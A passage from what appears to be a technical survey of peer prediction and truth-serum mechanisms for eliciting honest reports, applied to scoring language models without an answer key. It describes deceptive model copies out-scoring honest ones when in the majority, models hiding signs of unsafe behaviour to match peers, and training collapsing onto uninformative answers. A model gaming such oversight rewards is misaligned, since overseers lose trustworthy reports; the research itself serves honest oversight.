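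When the score is a training reward, "honesty is an equilibrium" means that once all the models are honest, training doesn't push any of them away from honesty. Training may still fail to make them honest. Suppose a developer trains a model against copies of itself, using the original peer prediction payments for the camera as the reward. The model always says "high" after a high signal, but says "low" after only some low signals. If it starts out saying "low" after more than two-thirds of low signals, "low" gets a higher reward on average after a low signal, and training makes the model more honest. If it starts below two-thirds, the copies say "high" so often that "high" gets the higher reward. Training then makes "high" more common, which raises its reward further, until the model always says "high".

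An experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that the starting point matters in practice. They scored four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, some of which were instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies scored lower than the honest ones when they were a minority, but higher when they made up at least half the group. A much smaller expert was harder to mislead.

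Some proofs cover what happens during training. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) showed that "no regret" (doing about as well over time as the best fixed strategy) does not guarantee that learners become honest. They also found a family of learning rules, based on accumulated rewards, that does lead to honesty under one mechanism that scores many questions together. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proves, for a related design, that the learners' final strategies, not just their strategies averaged over time, approach a truthful equilibrium. Both results are for idealised online learning, and large networks may behave differently in training.

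How the developer uses the scores also matters. Qiu and colleagues rank the answers to each question and train the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. This discards the size of the difference between scores, which a proper scoring rule depends on. For a buyer with a low signal about the camera with the excellent reputation, "low" has the higher expected score, −0.64 against −0.68. But a peer will say "high" with probability 0.67, and then "high" gets the higher score. Training on rankings would therefore favour "high", just as paying for agreement does. Averaging over many peers before ranking would not help, because "high" would still win whenever the design is good, which has a probability of 0.81. With the original prior of 0.7, the ranking and the expected score favour the same answer.

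The developer also can't fix a small margin by scaling up the payments. Multiplying every score by ten helps compensate a buyer for effort, but in training it also multiplies the noise by ten. Asking more questions would help.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Most evidence on how much models have in common comes from their answers, especially their wrong answers, because two good models will agree on many questions just by being right.

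Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the one with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different architectures.

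Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that also uses the models' probabilities:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Among 130 models, those from different developers were more similar the more capable they were. Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

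Newer studies report how strongly models' errors are correlated, which can be used to estimate how many independent answers a group of answers is equivalent to. The usual formula is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of answers and ρ is their average error correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation on forecasting questions, Hossain and colleagues on choosing the better of two responses, and Fortuna and Bertalanič on numerical estimates.

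| Study | Models | Error correlation | Worth in independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Answers from different open models | 0.59 | 1.65 of 30 |

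*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters. The tasks differ too much to rank the studies, but all of them find far less independence than the number of models suggests. The three frontier judges in the second row were each more than 90% accurate, yet they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

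The reason the errors coincide is less clear. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that shared training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would each produce the pattern, though removing the 5.5% of questions with a suspect key changed little. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider, while a frontier judge and an open model had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding open models to the study's six frontier judges made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. It also slightly raised the accuracy of the majority vote, but the three judges in the second row did better on their own.

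The evidence is more disputed for open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. On a scale where unrelated responses score 0.1 to 0.2, responses from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two responses to the same request will score as similar on this scale. It found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas scored above 0.8, its threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity. The second paper also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. Nobody has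 yet measured how similar people's responses to the same requests would be.

None of these studies directly measures a common prior, because two models can give the same answer while making different predictions about how others will answer. The studies did not ask the models for those predictions. Similar training makes a common prior more plausible, but also makes shared mistakes more likely.

### Different priors, different abilities, shared mistakes

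Models can fail a peer-based score for three reasons that are easy to confuse.

Two models with different priors may read the same test log and both recognise a sign of unsafe behaviour. If one learned mostly from logs of safe systems, it may expect other models to report "safe" even after seeing this sign. It may then score better by hiding what it found.

*Different abilities.* For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, so on many questions only a minority of the models knew the law. The only model that knows a statute is in the same position as the player who recognises the Iberian lynx, and a common prior would not help it. Differences in ability can also be useful. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the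 answers of weaker ones, the stronger models gained more where the two made different mistakes.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. Each of these questions had nine wrong options, and on some, all 37 models chose the same one.

A mechanism that tolerates private priors could help the model that read the log, but it would not help with a question that every model gets wrong.

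### A falsehood that every model believes

Peer-based scores cannot detect a shared falsehood even when every assumption behind them holds. Suppose a claim is true in one possible world and false in another, but the models' training text is the same in both. The models then receive the same signals in both worlds and, if they are honest, give the same reports. Since the designer sees only the reports, each model gets the same score whether the claim is true or false.

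The camera example can be adapted to show that models with a common prior and a strict incentive to report their beliefs may still report a false claim. If we replace the good design with "the training text often repeats the claim" and a high signal with "the model came to believe the claim", and keep the prior of 0.7 and the signal chances of 0.8 and 0.1, the peer prediction payments are the same as before. A model that believes the claim still expects the highest payment from saying "true". The mechanism works as intended, because the models report what they believe, but the payments don't depend on whether the claim is true.

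Suppose one model has worked out that the claim is false and knows that the text often repeats it. It expects 80% of its peers to say "true", so it expects −0.50 for answering "true" and −0.95 for the correct answer, "false". The guarantee does not cover this model, because what it knows is not one of the two signals in the designer's calculation.

The Bayesian truth serum can do better if there are enough such dissenters. Suppose 10% of the models say "false" and the geometric mean of the predictions for that answer is 5%. Each dissenter then earns an information score of ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69. The other 90% say "true", and if the mean prediction for that answer was 95%, they each earn −0.05. But if all the models say "true" and predicted that they all would, every model earns zero and the false claim goes undetected.

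Shared errors already cause problems for methods that rely on agreement between models. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that polling with 25 times the compute of a single answer did not consistently improve accuracy on five benchmarks. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) rewards each answer for helping to predict a final answer that the models produce together, so a mistake they all share would become part of the target.

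Comparing models works better where their mistakes differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement between different models to choose among 12 candidate answers to each question. This was the best method tested on every benchmark with room for improvement, and on one set of competition mathematics problems it gained as much as a perfect selector would have. The study also found that shared errors set a minimum error rate that agreement cannot reduce. The peer scores of Qiu and colleagues also work better in some subjects than in others. A model's average score correlated with its accuracy at 0.80 across areas of mathematics, but at −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ less in scientific subjects. Shared misconceptions could also explain the negative correlation, in which case a mechanism that tolerates different priors would not correct it.

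## Private priors: what is impossible, and what two reports achieve

Ann and Dora both put the probability that another buyer likes his pictures at 0.34. Ann's prior on the good design was 0.7 and her own pictures are blurry, while Dora's prior was only about 0.06 and her pictures are sharp. (The example is from Witkowski and Parkes, who put Dora's prior at 0.06125, but the prior that gives exactly Ann's probability is 7/115, or about 0.0609.) Therefore, no payment can make honesty strictly best for both women if the designer questions them only after they have used their cameras.

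### The equal-beliefs proof

Suppose the designer asks each buyer for one report after the buyer has her signal. The report can contain anything, including an answer, a forecast or a full statement of her prior. Let u(m, r) be the payment to a buyer who reports m when her peers report r.

1. Assume that the peers are honest. Ann and Dora both now give the good design a probability of 0.341, and they agree on the signal chances of 0.8 and 0.1. They therefore have the same beliefs about all their peers' signals.
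2. Assume that they also expect the same of their peers' priors. They then have the same beliefs about everything the peers will report. Let U(m) be the average of u(m, r) under those beliefs. It is the same function for both women.
3. Ann's honest report, a, contains "low", and Dora's, d, contains "high". The two reports therefore differ.
4. A strict incentive for Ann requires U(a) > U(d).
5. A strict incentive for Dora requires U(d) > U(a), which contradicts step 4.

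At best, the designer can set U(a) = U(d), which leaves both women indifferent between the two reports.

Paying different people by different rules does not help, because Ann and Dora could be the same buyer in two possible situations. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) notes that the argument holds even with different rules, provided that the designer does not know who has which prior. Asking in several rounds does not help either, because a series of questions asked after the signal arrives is equivalent to one question that asks for a complete plan of answers (Zhang and Chen, 2014, *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*).

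Zhang and Chen use a similar chain of inequalities for reporters with a common prior, where the problem arises only if two signals lead to the same beliefs about peers. With private priors, the problem is pervasive. In the camera example, a reporter with either signal can hold any belief between 0.1 and 0.8 about a peer, given a suitable prior. Many mechanisms rule this out by assumption. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018), for example, says it is common to assume that two reporters have the same beliefs about others if and only if they received the same signal.

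Step 2 of the proof does not apply to the truth serums. If Ann's peers share her prior of 0.7, they predict 0.76 or 0.34, depending on their signals. If Dora's peers share hers, they predict 0.34 or 0.11. The two women then expect different predictions from their peers, and a payment that uses those predictions can treat them differently. But if priors are private, Dora's peers may have the same priors as Ann's, in which case this difference disappears.

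A designer who collects only answers, without predictions, fails even when the reporters share a prior. Faltings and colleagues prove this with priors that act like imaginary past reviews. A prior worth three high reviews and two low ones becomes three of each after a low signal, and a prior worth two high reviews and three low ones becomes the same after a high signal. Radanovic's *Elicitation and Aggregation of Crowd Information* (2016) proves a similar result for payments that compare a reporter with any number of peers.

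One solution is to exclude reporters like Dora. Faltings and colleagues show that paying for agreement is strictly truthful, whatever the priors, if all reporters consider their own signal the most likely signal for a peer. This condition is reasonable for people who count the customers in the same restaurant at the same time. Ann meets it, since she gives a peer's low signal a probability of 0.66, but Dora doesn't, since she gives a peer's high signal only 0.34. The condition excludes reporters whose experience contradicts a strong expectation, and their reports are often the most informative.

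### Using reports on other cameras

Radanovic and Faltings (2015), in *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs*, found a mechanism that works for both women and asks only for their signals, but it needs other, similar products. They call a group of reporters *homogeneous* if a product of a given type produces each signal with the same probability for every reporter. The reporters may still disagree about those probabilities and about how common each type is.

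Suppose the shop sells many cameras, each with several buyers. The designer scores Ann as follows.

1. Ann and a peer, Cal, report on the same camera.
2. For each camera that Ann has not reviewed, the designer draws one buyer's report at random.
3. If these reports do not include every possible answer at least twice, Ann receives zero.
4. Otherwise, the designer picks two cameras whose drawn report matches Ann's answer, and draws a second buyer's report for each.
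5. Ann receives ½ + A − ½B. A is 1 if the second report on the first of these cameras matches Cal's, and B is 1 if the two second reports match each other. Otherwise they are 0.

If Ann says "low", the designer in effect uses other cameras with a "low" report to forecast what Cal will say. Let f(z) be the probability Ann gives to a second buyer reporting z after a first buyer has given the answer she gave. Let p(z) be her belief that Cal reports z. If the reports in step 2 are varied enough, her expected score is

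½ + Σ p(z)f(z) − ½ Σ f(z)².

This is the quadratic rule for a forecast f, so she does best when f equals p. In a homogeneous group, she achieves this by answering honestly, because she learns as much about a stranger's camera from that stranger's low signal as she learns about her own camera from her own low signal. The designer doesn't need to know f, because it comes from the reports.

| | Chance that Cal says "high" | Chance that a second buyer says "high" after a first said "low" | The same, after a first said "high" |
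|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Dora | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.34 |

Ann's belief about Cal matches the column for "low" and Dora's matches the column for "high", so both are honest. They agree about this camera but not about the rest of the catalogue, so step 2 of the equal-beliefs proof fails. The optimist with a prior of 0.95 and blurry pictures is honest too, expecting 0.778 for "low" and 0.761 for "high".

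Step 3 prevents a different kind of cheating. If the designer paid Ann whenever two drawn reports matched her answer, Ann could raise her chance of being paid by giving a common answer. With two possible answers, the designer needs at least four other cameras.

The mechanism also requires each buyer to apply the same prior to all the cameras. Suppose Dora is pessimistic only about this camera and has a prior of 0.7 for the rest. She then expects second buyers to say "high" 34% of the time after a "low" and 76% after a "high". Her belief about Cal is 0.34, so she reports "low" despite her sharp pictures. Private priors therefore cause trouble here only when they are opinions about one camera rather than about cameras in general.

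### Reporters whose signals mean different things

In a *heterogeneous* group, the same type of product may produce signals with different probabilities for different reporters. Radanovic and Faltings state that no mechanism can then make honesty a strict equilibrium for every set of beliefs. In their proof sketch, one reporter thinks that her peers swap two of the labels.

Eva, for example, agrees with Ann about everybody else, but she likes the pictures that others dislike. She gets a high signal with probability 0.2 from a good design and 0.9 from a poor one. When Eva gets a low signal, she learns exactly what Ann learns from a high one. Both then give the good design a probability of 0.95, and both have the same beliefs about their peers' reports on this camera and every other. The equal-beliefs proof applies again, and this time reports on other cameras cannot distinguish the two women.

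Radanovic and Faltings therefore settle for consistency, meaning that a reporter always gives the same answer for the same signal and different answers for different signals. The divergence-based truth serum compares the predictions of people who gave the same answer, and they modify it to compare each reporter only with herself. The original comparison fails with private priors because Ann and Dora make the same prediction but give different answers.

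- She evaluates several similar objects, one after another. For each, she gives an answer and predicts how others will answer.
- The designer scores each prediction against a random peer's answer with the quadratic rule.
- At the end, she gets one extra point unless two of her predictions that accompany the same answer differ by more than a random threshold. The difference is half the sum of the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities.

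For example, Ann predicts 0.76 after a high signal and 0.34 after a low one. By this measure, the predictions differ by 0.18. If she answers "high" in both cases, she loses the extra point whenever the threshold is below 0.18. She avoids the risk by giving different answers.

She must not know which object is the last, or she could sometimes mislabel it safely. If she has seen only high signals before the last object and its signal is low, she can safely give any answer that she has not used before. The designer therefore decides at random, after each object, whether there will be another.

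Honesty is only weakly optimal, because a reporter who always swaps "high" and "low" is just as consistent. Radanovic and Faltings expect people to be honest anyway, because honesty is the only consistent strategy that needs no coordination. The designer could notice a swap, since "low" would come with the higher predictions. But the designer could not safely punish it, because Eva's honest reports look exactly the same.

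They also show that honesty remains a weak equilibrium if some reporters answer at random without looking. Random answers move every prediction towards the same fixed distribution, but predictions after different signals still differ.

### Asking before and after the signal

Witkowski and Parkes avoid the equal-beliefs proof with a single camera by asking the buyer for a forecast before she opens the box. The designer must be able to get one report before the reporter has her signal and another afterwards, a requirement they call *temporal separation*. For example, a travel site could ask at booking and again after the stay, and a conference could ask a reviewer when she has seen only a paper's abstract and again when she has read the paper.

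Their basic mechanism has four steps.

1. Before the box arrives, Ann states the probability y that another buyer will get a high signal.
2. After using the camera, she states a new probability, y′.
3. The designer records her signal as high if y′ is above y and as low if it is below.
4. Ann receives the sum of two proper scores, one for y and one for y′, both against the signal that the designer recorded for Cal.

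Ann first reports 0.59, then 0.34 after seeing her blurry pictures. The forecast fell, so the designer records "low". Under the quadratic rule, she receives the following.

| Cal's recorded signal | Score for 0.59 | Score for 0.34 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.832 | 0.564 | 1.40 |
| Low | 0.652 | 0.884 | 1.54 |

(Witkowski and Parkes print 1.54 for a high peer, but by their own formula that is the total for a low one.)

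Dora's forecast rises from 0.14 to 0.34, so the designer records "high". Ann and Dora make the same second forecast, as expected from the equal-beliefs proof, and only their first forecasts differ. Ann could imitate Dora by opening with 0.14, but this would lower her expected score by (0.59 − 0.14)², or about 0.20.

The method relies on a high signal always raising the forecast and a low one always lowering it. To see why this holds, let F be the chance of a high signal, which depends on the unknown design. Before opening the box, the buyer's forecast is p = E[F]. After a high signal it becomes

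p(h) = E[F²]/E[F] = p + Var(F)/p,

and after a low signal it becomes

p(l) = p − Var(F)/(1 − p).

The variance is positive as long as she thinks at least two designs with different signal chances are possible. For Ann it is 0.103, which moves her probability from 0.59 to either 0.76 or 0.34. Witkowski and Parkes call a prior *admissible* if it meets this condition and no design makes either signal certain.

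Asking buyers for their whole prior before they open the box would also work, but even with two designs and two signals, each buyer would have to state three probabilities and a signal. The basic mechanism asks for only two probabilities.

The incentive to be truthful can be weak. Ann has to raise her second forecast from 0.34 to above 0.59 to be recorded as "high" after a low signal, which lowers her expected score by 0.063. The optimist's forecast falls only from 0.77 to 0.67, so the same lie lowers her expected score by about 0.01. The designer can multiply the payments if buyers have outside reasons to lie, but has to guess by how much.

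Buyers can still coordinate on useless reports. Witkowski and Parkes suggest having buyers report on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of stating probabilities. If the two reports must differ, everyone can say 9 and then 10 without looking at the pictures. The designer then records "high" for everyone, and each buyer receives 1.99, the most that two different reports can earn, while honest buyers with Ann's prior earn 1.56 on average.

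### An equilibrium for reporters who know nothing of one another's priors

In the usual truthful equilibrium, each reporter averages over what her peers might know, so she needs beliefs about their priors. Witkowski and Parkes use an *ex post subjective equilibrium*, in which each reporter's strategy maximizes her expected score, calculated with her own prior, whatever admissible priors she and her peers have. It is "subjective" because each reporter uses her own probabilities, and "ex post" because she would not change her report if she learned her peers' priors.

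Honesty meets this definition in the basic mechanism because the designer records an honest peer's signal correctly whatever his prior. Cal's prior affects how far his forecast moves, but not in which direction. The designer still records an honest optimist with blurry pictures as "low", so a buyer who suspects that many of her peers are optimists has no reason to lie, though she could have one in ordinary peer prediction.

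The concept is stronger than an ordinary Bayesian equilibrium but weaker than a dominant strategy, since it still requires the peers to be honest. Reporters also have to know that everyone's prior is admissible.

Witkowski and Parkes stress in an earlier version of the paper, *Peer Prediction with Private Beliefs*, that a buyer's prior can be wrong while her signal is still evidence about the camera. The shop can therefore publish the share of recorded high signals, and each reader can combine it with her own prior.

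### Replacing the second forecast with an answer

Witkowski and Parkes also designed "shadow" mechanisms, in which the buyer gives a forecast before opening the box and says only "high" or "low" afterwards. The designer raises her forecast y by a fixed step δ if she says "high" and lowers it by δ if she says "low", then uses the quadratic rule to score this shadow forecast against Cal's answer. The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum shifts and scores a peer's forecast in the same way. With a common prior, that forecast lies between the buyer's two possible beliefs, but with private priors, only her own earlier forecast is sure to lie between them.

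Using her own forecast gives her a reason to distort it. Suppose her true first forecast is p and she intends to answer honestly. The shadow forecast will be y + δ with probability p and y − δ with probability 1 − p, which averages y + δ(2p − 1). Her expected score is highest when this average equals p, so she wants to state

y = p + δ(1 − 2p).

With p = 0.59 and δ = 0.2, she would say 0.554, slightly closer to one half than her true forecast. This best misreport depends only on p and δ, so the designer can make the adjustment for her. In the compact version of the mechanism, the designer takes her stated y and scores the forecast

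(1 − 2δ)y + 2δx,

where x is 1 for "high" and 0 for "low". She now does best by stating her true forecast. With δ = 0.2, Ann's shadow forecast is 0.354 if she says "low" and 0.754 if she says "high", close to her actual beliefs of 0.339 and 0.764. If she says "low" and Cal says "high", she receives 0.583.

The step must not be too large. Let Δ be the gap between the buyer's two possible beliefs, p(h) − p(l), which is 0.425 for Ann. Compared with stating her exact belief after each signal, honest reporting lowers her expected score by

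p(1 − p)(Δ − 2δ)².

If she instead gives the same answer whatever she sees, and chooses her first forecast to suit, her expected score falls by p(1 − p)Δ². Honesty is therefore strictly better when δ lies between 0 and Δ. A step of δ = Δ/2 is ideal because the shadow forecasts then equal her true beliefs. Witkowski and Parkes also allow δ = Δ, where honesty only ties with a constant answer. They exclude δ = ½, where the first forecast drops out of the formula.

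The step can be too large, as it is for the optimist. Her two possible beliefs are 0.80 and 0.67, so Δ is only 0.13. With δ = 0.2, she loses 0.013 by being honest but only 0.003 by stating 0.61 and then saying "high" regardless.

A longer version adds a separate score for the first forecast. This halves the correction and allows any step below 2Δ except 1, where the forecast again drops out.

The next table compares how widely priors can vary before a buyer lies, using the camera's signal chances of 0.8 and 0.1. Each row assumes the other buyers are honest.

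| Mechanism | Priors at which she is honest | Highest odds divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction, logarithmic rule | 0.19 to 0.90 | 36 |
| Compact shadow mechanism, δ = 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.91 | about 200 |
| Compact shadow mechanism, δ = 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.98 | about 5,700 |
| Forecasts before and after | Any between 0 and 1 | No limit |

A smaller step allows more varied priors but weakens the incentive. Ann's advantage from honesty over a constant answer is 0.044 with a step of 0.2 and 0.018 with a step of 0.05. To choose a step, the designer also has to know a lower bound on Δ for every reporter, which is much less than knowing their priors. The basic mechanism needs no such bound, but it requires a second probability.

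### What the two reports still assume

Both mechanisms work only for questions with two possible answers. With more than two, the direction of change may not identify the signal. Suppose a hotel guest expects 30% of the other guests to give four stars and 40% to give five. After a four-star stay, she might raise both figures to 45%. A designer could instead record the answer whose probability rose by the largest factor, which here is four stars (1.5 times, against 1.125 for five stars). This would be correct if a reporter's own signal always has the largest relative rise, which Faltings and colleagues call the self-predicting condition. Each reporter would have to state a full probability distribution twice, which Witkowski and Parkes consider a heavy burden for people.

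Reporters must also believe that their own signal makes a peer more likely to receive the same signal. Radanovic calls this the self-correlated condition and considers it arguably the weakest of the conditions on how reporters update. Eva violates it, because when she dislikes her pictures, her forecast rises from 0.59 to 0.76 and the designer records "high". If the designer asked her beforehand whether her taste is unusual, she would have no strict reason to admit it. She could imitate Ann from the start, treating each low signal as Ann would treat a high one, and expect the same payments as Ann.

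Timing also matters, because the change in the forecast should reflect only the buyer's signal. Suppose Ann gives her first forecast of 0.59, then reads one honest "high" review while she waits for delivery. The review raises her forecast to 0.76, and her own blurry pictures lower it to 0.66. The designer compares 0.66 with 0.59 and wrongly records "high". To avoid this, the shop should ask for the first forecast just before the buyer opens the box, after she has seen any public information.

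### Before and after for a language model

With a language model, the designer can enforce this order by asking for each forecast in a fresh context and including the evidence only in the second. Suppose a model trained mostly on logs of safe systems forecasts that 90% of its peers will report "safe". If it then finds a sign of danger and lowers its forecast to 80%, the designer records "unsafe", even though 80% is still a large majority.

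The first context must contain everything the peers will see. Suppose a model expects 50% of its peers to say "safe" before it sees a test log. The log looks reassuring at first, so the model raises its forecast to 80%, but after careful reasoning it finds a flaw and lowers the forecast to 70%. If the designer asks for the first forecast before showing the log, the forecast rises from 50% to 70% and the designer records "safe". If the designer shows the log first and asks for an immediate forecast, it falls from 80% to 70% and the designer records "unsafe". However, the model may notice the flaw even when it answers immediately, in which case the first forecast already includes part of the signal.

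Training creates a similar problem that a fresh context cannot remove. If a model's training data included the log, or a discussion of its flaw, the model may give the same forecast with and without the log in the prompt. The basic mechanism then has no change in forecast to use, and the compact shadow mechanism can lose its strict incentive. With a step of 0.05, a model that already believes 0.34 can state 0.38 and then "low", or 0.27 and then "high". Both reports lead to a shadow forecast of 0.34 and so have the same expected score. Designers therefore need evidence that is unpublished or newer than the models' training data.

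The inconsistency that Filbry and colleagues found between separate chats can also reverse the recorded direction of a change in forecast. Suppose each stated forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. When the true forecast falls by 0.10, as the optimist's does, the designer records the wrong direction about 8% of the time. When it moves by only 0.02, as with weak signals of 60% and 40%, the error rate is 39%. Averaging 100 chats for each forecast would reduce that 39% to below 1%, but would not remove a bias that depends on how the two prompts differ.

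A developer who uses the scores as a training reward should ask each question only once. The mechanism rewards the model's first forecast, made without the evidence, for predicting the peers' signals on that question. If the developer repeats the question, the model can learn the answer from the rewards, and its first forecast will move towards its forecast with the evidence.

Witkowski and Parkes suggest that some tasks may not need the first forecast. If a designer shows a reporter two sets of image tags and asks which is better, the reporter has no reason to favour either beforehand, so her first forecast should be one half. With language models, the designer could show two answers in random order. A verdict for the first answer should then raise the forecast above one half, and even paying for agreement would reward honesty. This works only if the verdict is all the model learns from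 reading the answers. If a model prefers the short answer but knows that its peers usually prefer long ones, it will expect most of them to choose the long one, and paying for agreement then rewards it for choosing the long one too.

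## Scoring over many questions, and checking a few

A designer who asks models to compare many pairs of answers can see from the reports how often they prefer the longer one, and can then give them a smaller reward for agreeing on it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways for a designer to work without knowing the prior. The designer can ask reporters for the missing probabilities, as the truth serums do, or have each one answer several questions drawn independently from the same distribution. The second way requires no forecasts and lets reporters have different priors, but they must see the questions as alike.

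### Subtracting the agreement to expect anyway

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed the first such rule, for questions with two answers. It rewards two reporters for giving the same answer to the same question, and subtracts how often their answers to different questions match. Suppose Ann and Ben rate the same four cameras.

| Camera | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
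|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | High | Low | High | Low |
| Ben | High | Low | High | High |

They agree on three cameras out of four, or 0.75. There are 12 ways to compare Ann's rating of one camera with Ben's rating of a different one, and 5 of these pairs match, or 0.42. Ann's score is 0.75 − 0.42 = 0.33. If she had said "high" four times without looking, she would still have agreed with Ben on three cameras, but 9 of the 12 other pairs would also have matched, for a score of zero. (The original rule compares only a sample of the other questions, which gives the same score on average.)

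In the running example, with a prior of 0.7, honest buyers match with probability 0.72 on the same camera and 0.52 on different ones, so each expects a payment of 0.21. Always saying "high" pays nothing here, although it pays more than honesty under peer prediction. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays any reporter more than the one in which everyone makes an effort and reports truthfully.

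The rule also solves the problem of the camera with the excellent reputation. A report of "low" counts for Ann if it matches Ben's rating of the same camera and against her if it matches his rating of another. If her prior is 0.95 and her pictures are blurry, she believes Ben will say "low" about this camera with probability 0.33 and about another with probability 0.24. She therefore expects to gain about 0.10 by saying "low" and to lose the same amount by saying "high".

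The other cameras serve the same purpose as the first forecast in Witkowski and Parkes's before-and-after mechanism. Here too, an optimist and a pessimist can both be honest without knowing each other's priors. The reporters may also differ in skill, as long as each is right at least half the time.

### More than two answers

When a question has more possible answers, some different answers tend to occur together. Suppose Ann and Ben each rate 100 cameras with five, four or one star, and their honest ratings are as follows.

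| | Ben: 5 stars | Ben: 4 stars | Ben: 1 star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 5 stars | 25 | 13 | 2 |
| Ann: 4 stars | 13 | 11 | 6 |
| Ann: 1 star | 2 | 6 | 22 |

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, each of them earns 0.58 − 0.34 = 0.24 by answering honestly. But if both say "five" whenever they mean four, each earns 0.84 − 0.58 = 0.26.

The *correlated agreement* rule of Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, removes this gain. For each pair of answers i and j, let

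Δ(i, j) = P(Ann's signal is i and Ben's is j) − P(Ann's signal is i) × P(Ben's signal is j).

This is positive if the pair is more common on the same question than across different questions. For five and four stars, Δ is 0.13 − 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.01. The designer treats every pair with a positive Δ as a match and subtracts as before. The matches are 5–5, 5–4, 4–5, 4–4 and 1–1, and honest reporting earns 0.26.

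No joint strategy can earn more than honesty. When both are honest, their expected score is the sum of the positive entries of Δ. Any other pair of strategies earns a weighted sum of the entries, with weights between 0 and 1, which cannot exceed the honest score. But calling every four a five still earns 0.26, because the rule treats the two ratings identically. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for a strict incentive, which is that no two rows and no two columns of Δ have the same pattern of signs.

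The designer needs only the signs of Δ, not the full prior. A designer who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from reports on many questions. Shnayder and colleagues show that honesty then does at least approximately as well as any other strategy.

The *square root agreement rule* separates fours from fives by paying more for rarer matches. Kamble, Shah and colleagues (2015), in *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms*, divide the reward for matching on an answer by the square root of how often two other reporters both give that answer. In the example, a match on five stars pays 1/√0.25 = 2.0 and a match on four pays 1/√0.11 = 3.0. After a four-star experience, Ann thinks Ben is more likely to say "five" (13/30) than "four" (11/30), but she expects a reward of 1.11 for saying "four" and only 0.87 for saying "five".

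### Paying for shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, explain why such rules work. They propose paying Ann the *mutual information* between her answers and Ben's, a measure of how much one set of answers reveals about the other. The standard measure, due to Claude Shannon, is

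Σ p(i, j) ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))],

where p(i, j) is the probability that Ann answers i and Ben answers j on the same question. It is zero if the answers are unrelated.

Whatever strategy Ann uses, she chooses her report from her own signal without seeing Ben's. Randomly changing or merging her answers, known as garbling, cannot increase their mutual information with his (the *data processing inequality*). Honesty therefore gives Ann the highest expected payment whatever Ben does, which makes it a *dominant strategy* and not just an equilibrium. In the camera example, the mutual information is 0.092 when both buyers are honest, and it falls to 0.033 if Ann says "high" after half of her low signals.

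Several earlier mechanisms fit the framework. When both reporters are honest, Dasgupta and Ghosh's score equals half of another kind of mutual information, the sum of the absolute values of Δ. Kong and Schoenebeck show that using Ann's answer to improve a forecast of Ben's raises the forecast's logarithmic score, on average, by the Shannon mutual information between the two answers. This result connects the framework to peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum.

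The designer would have to know the probabilities p(i, j) to calculate the payment. With finitely many questions, the designer can only estimate them, and in a small batch even random answers usually look somewhat related. Kong and Schoenebeck's exact guarantee therefore assumes infinitely many questions.

### A score that needs only four questions

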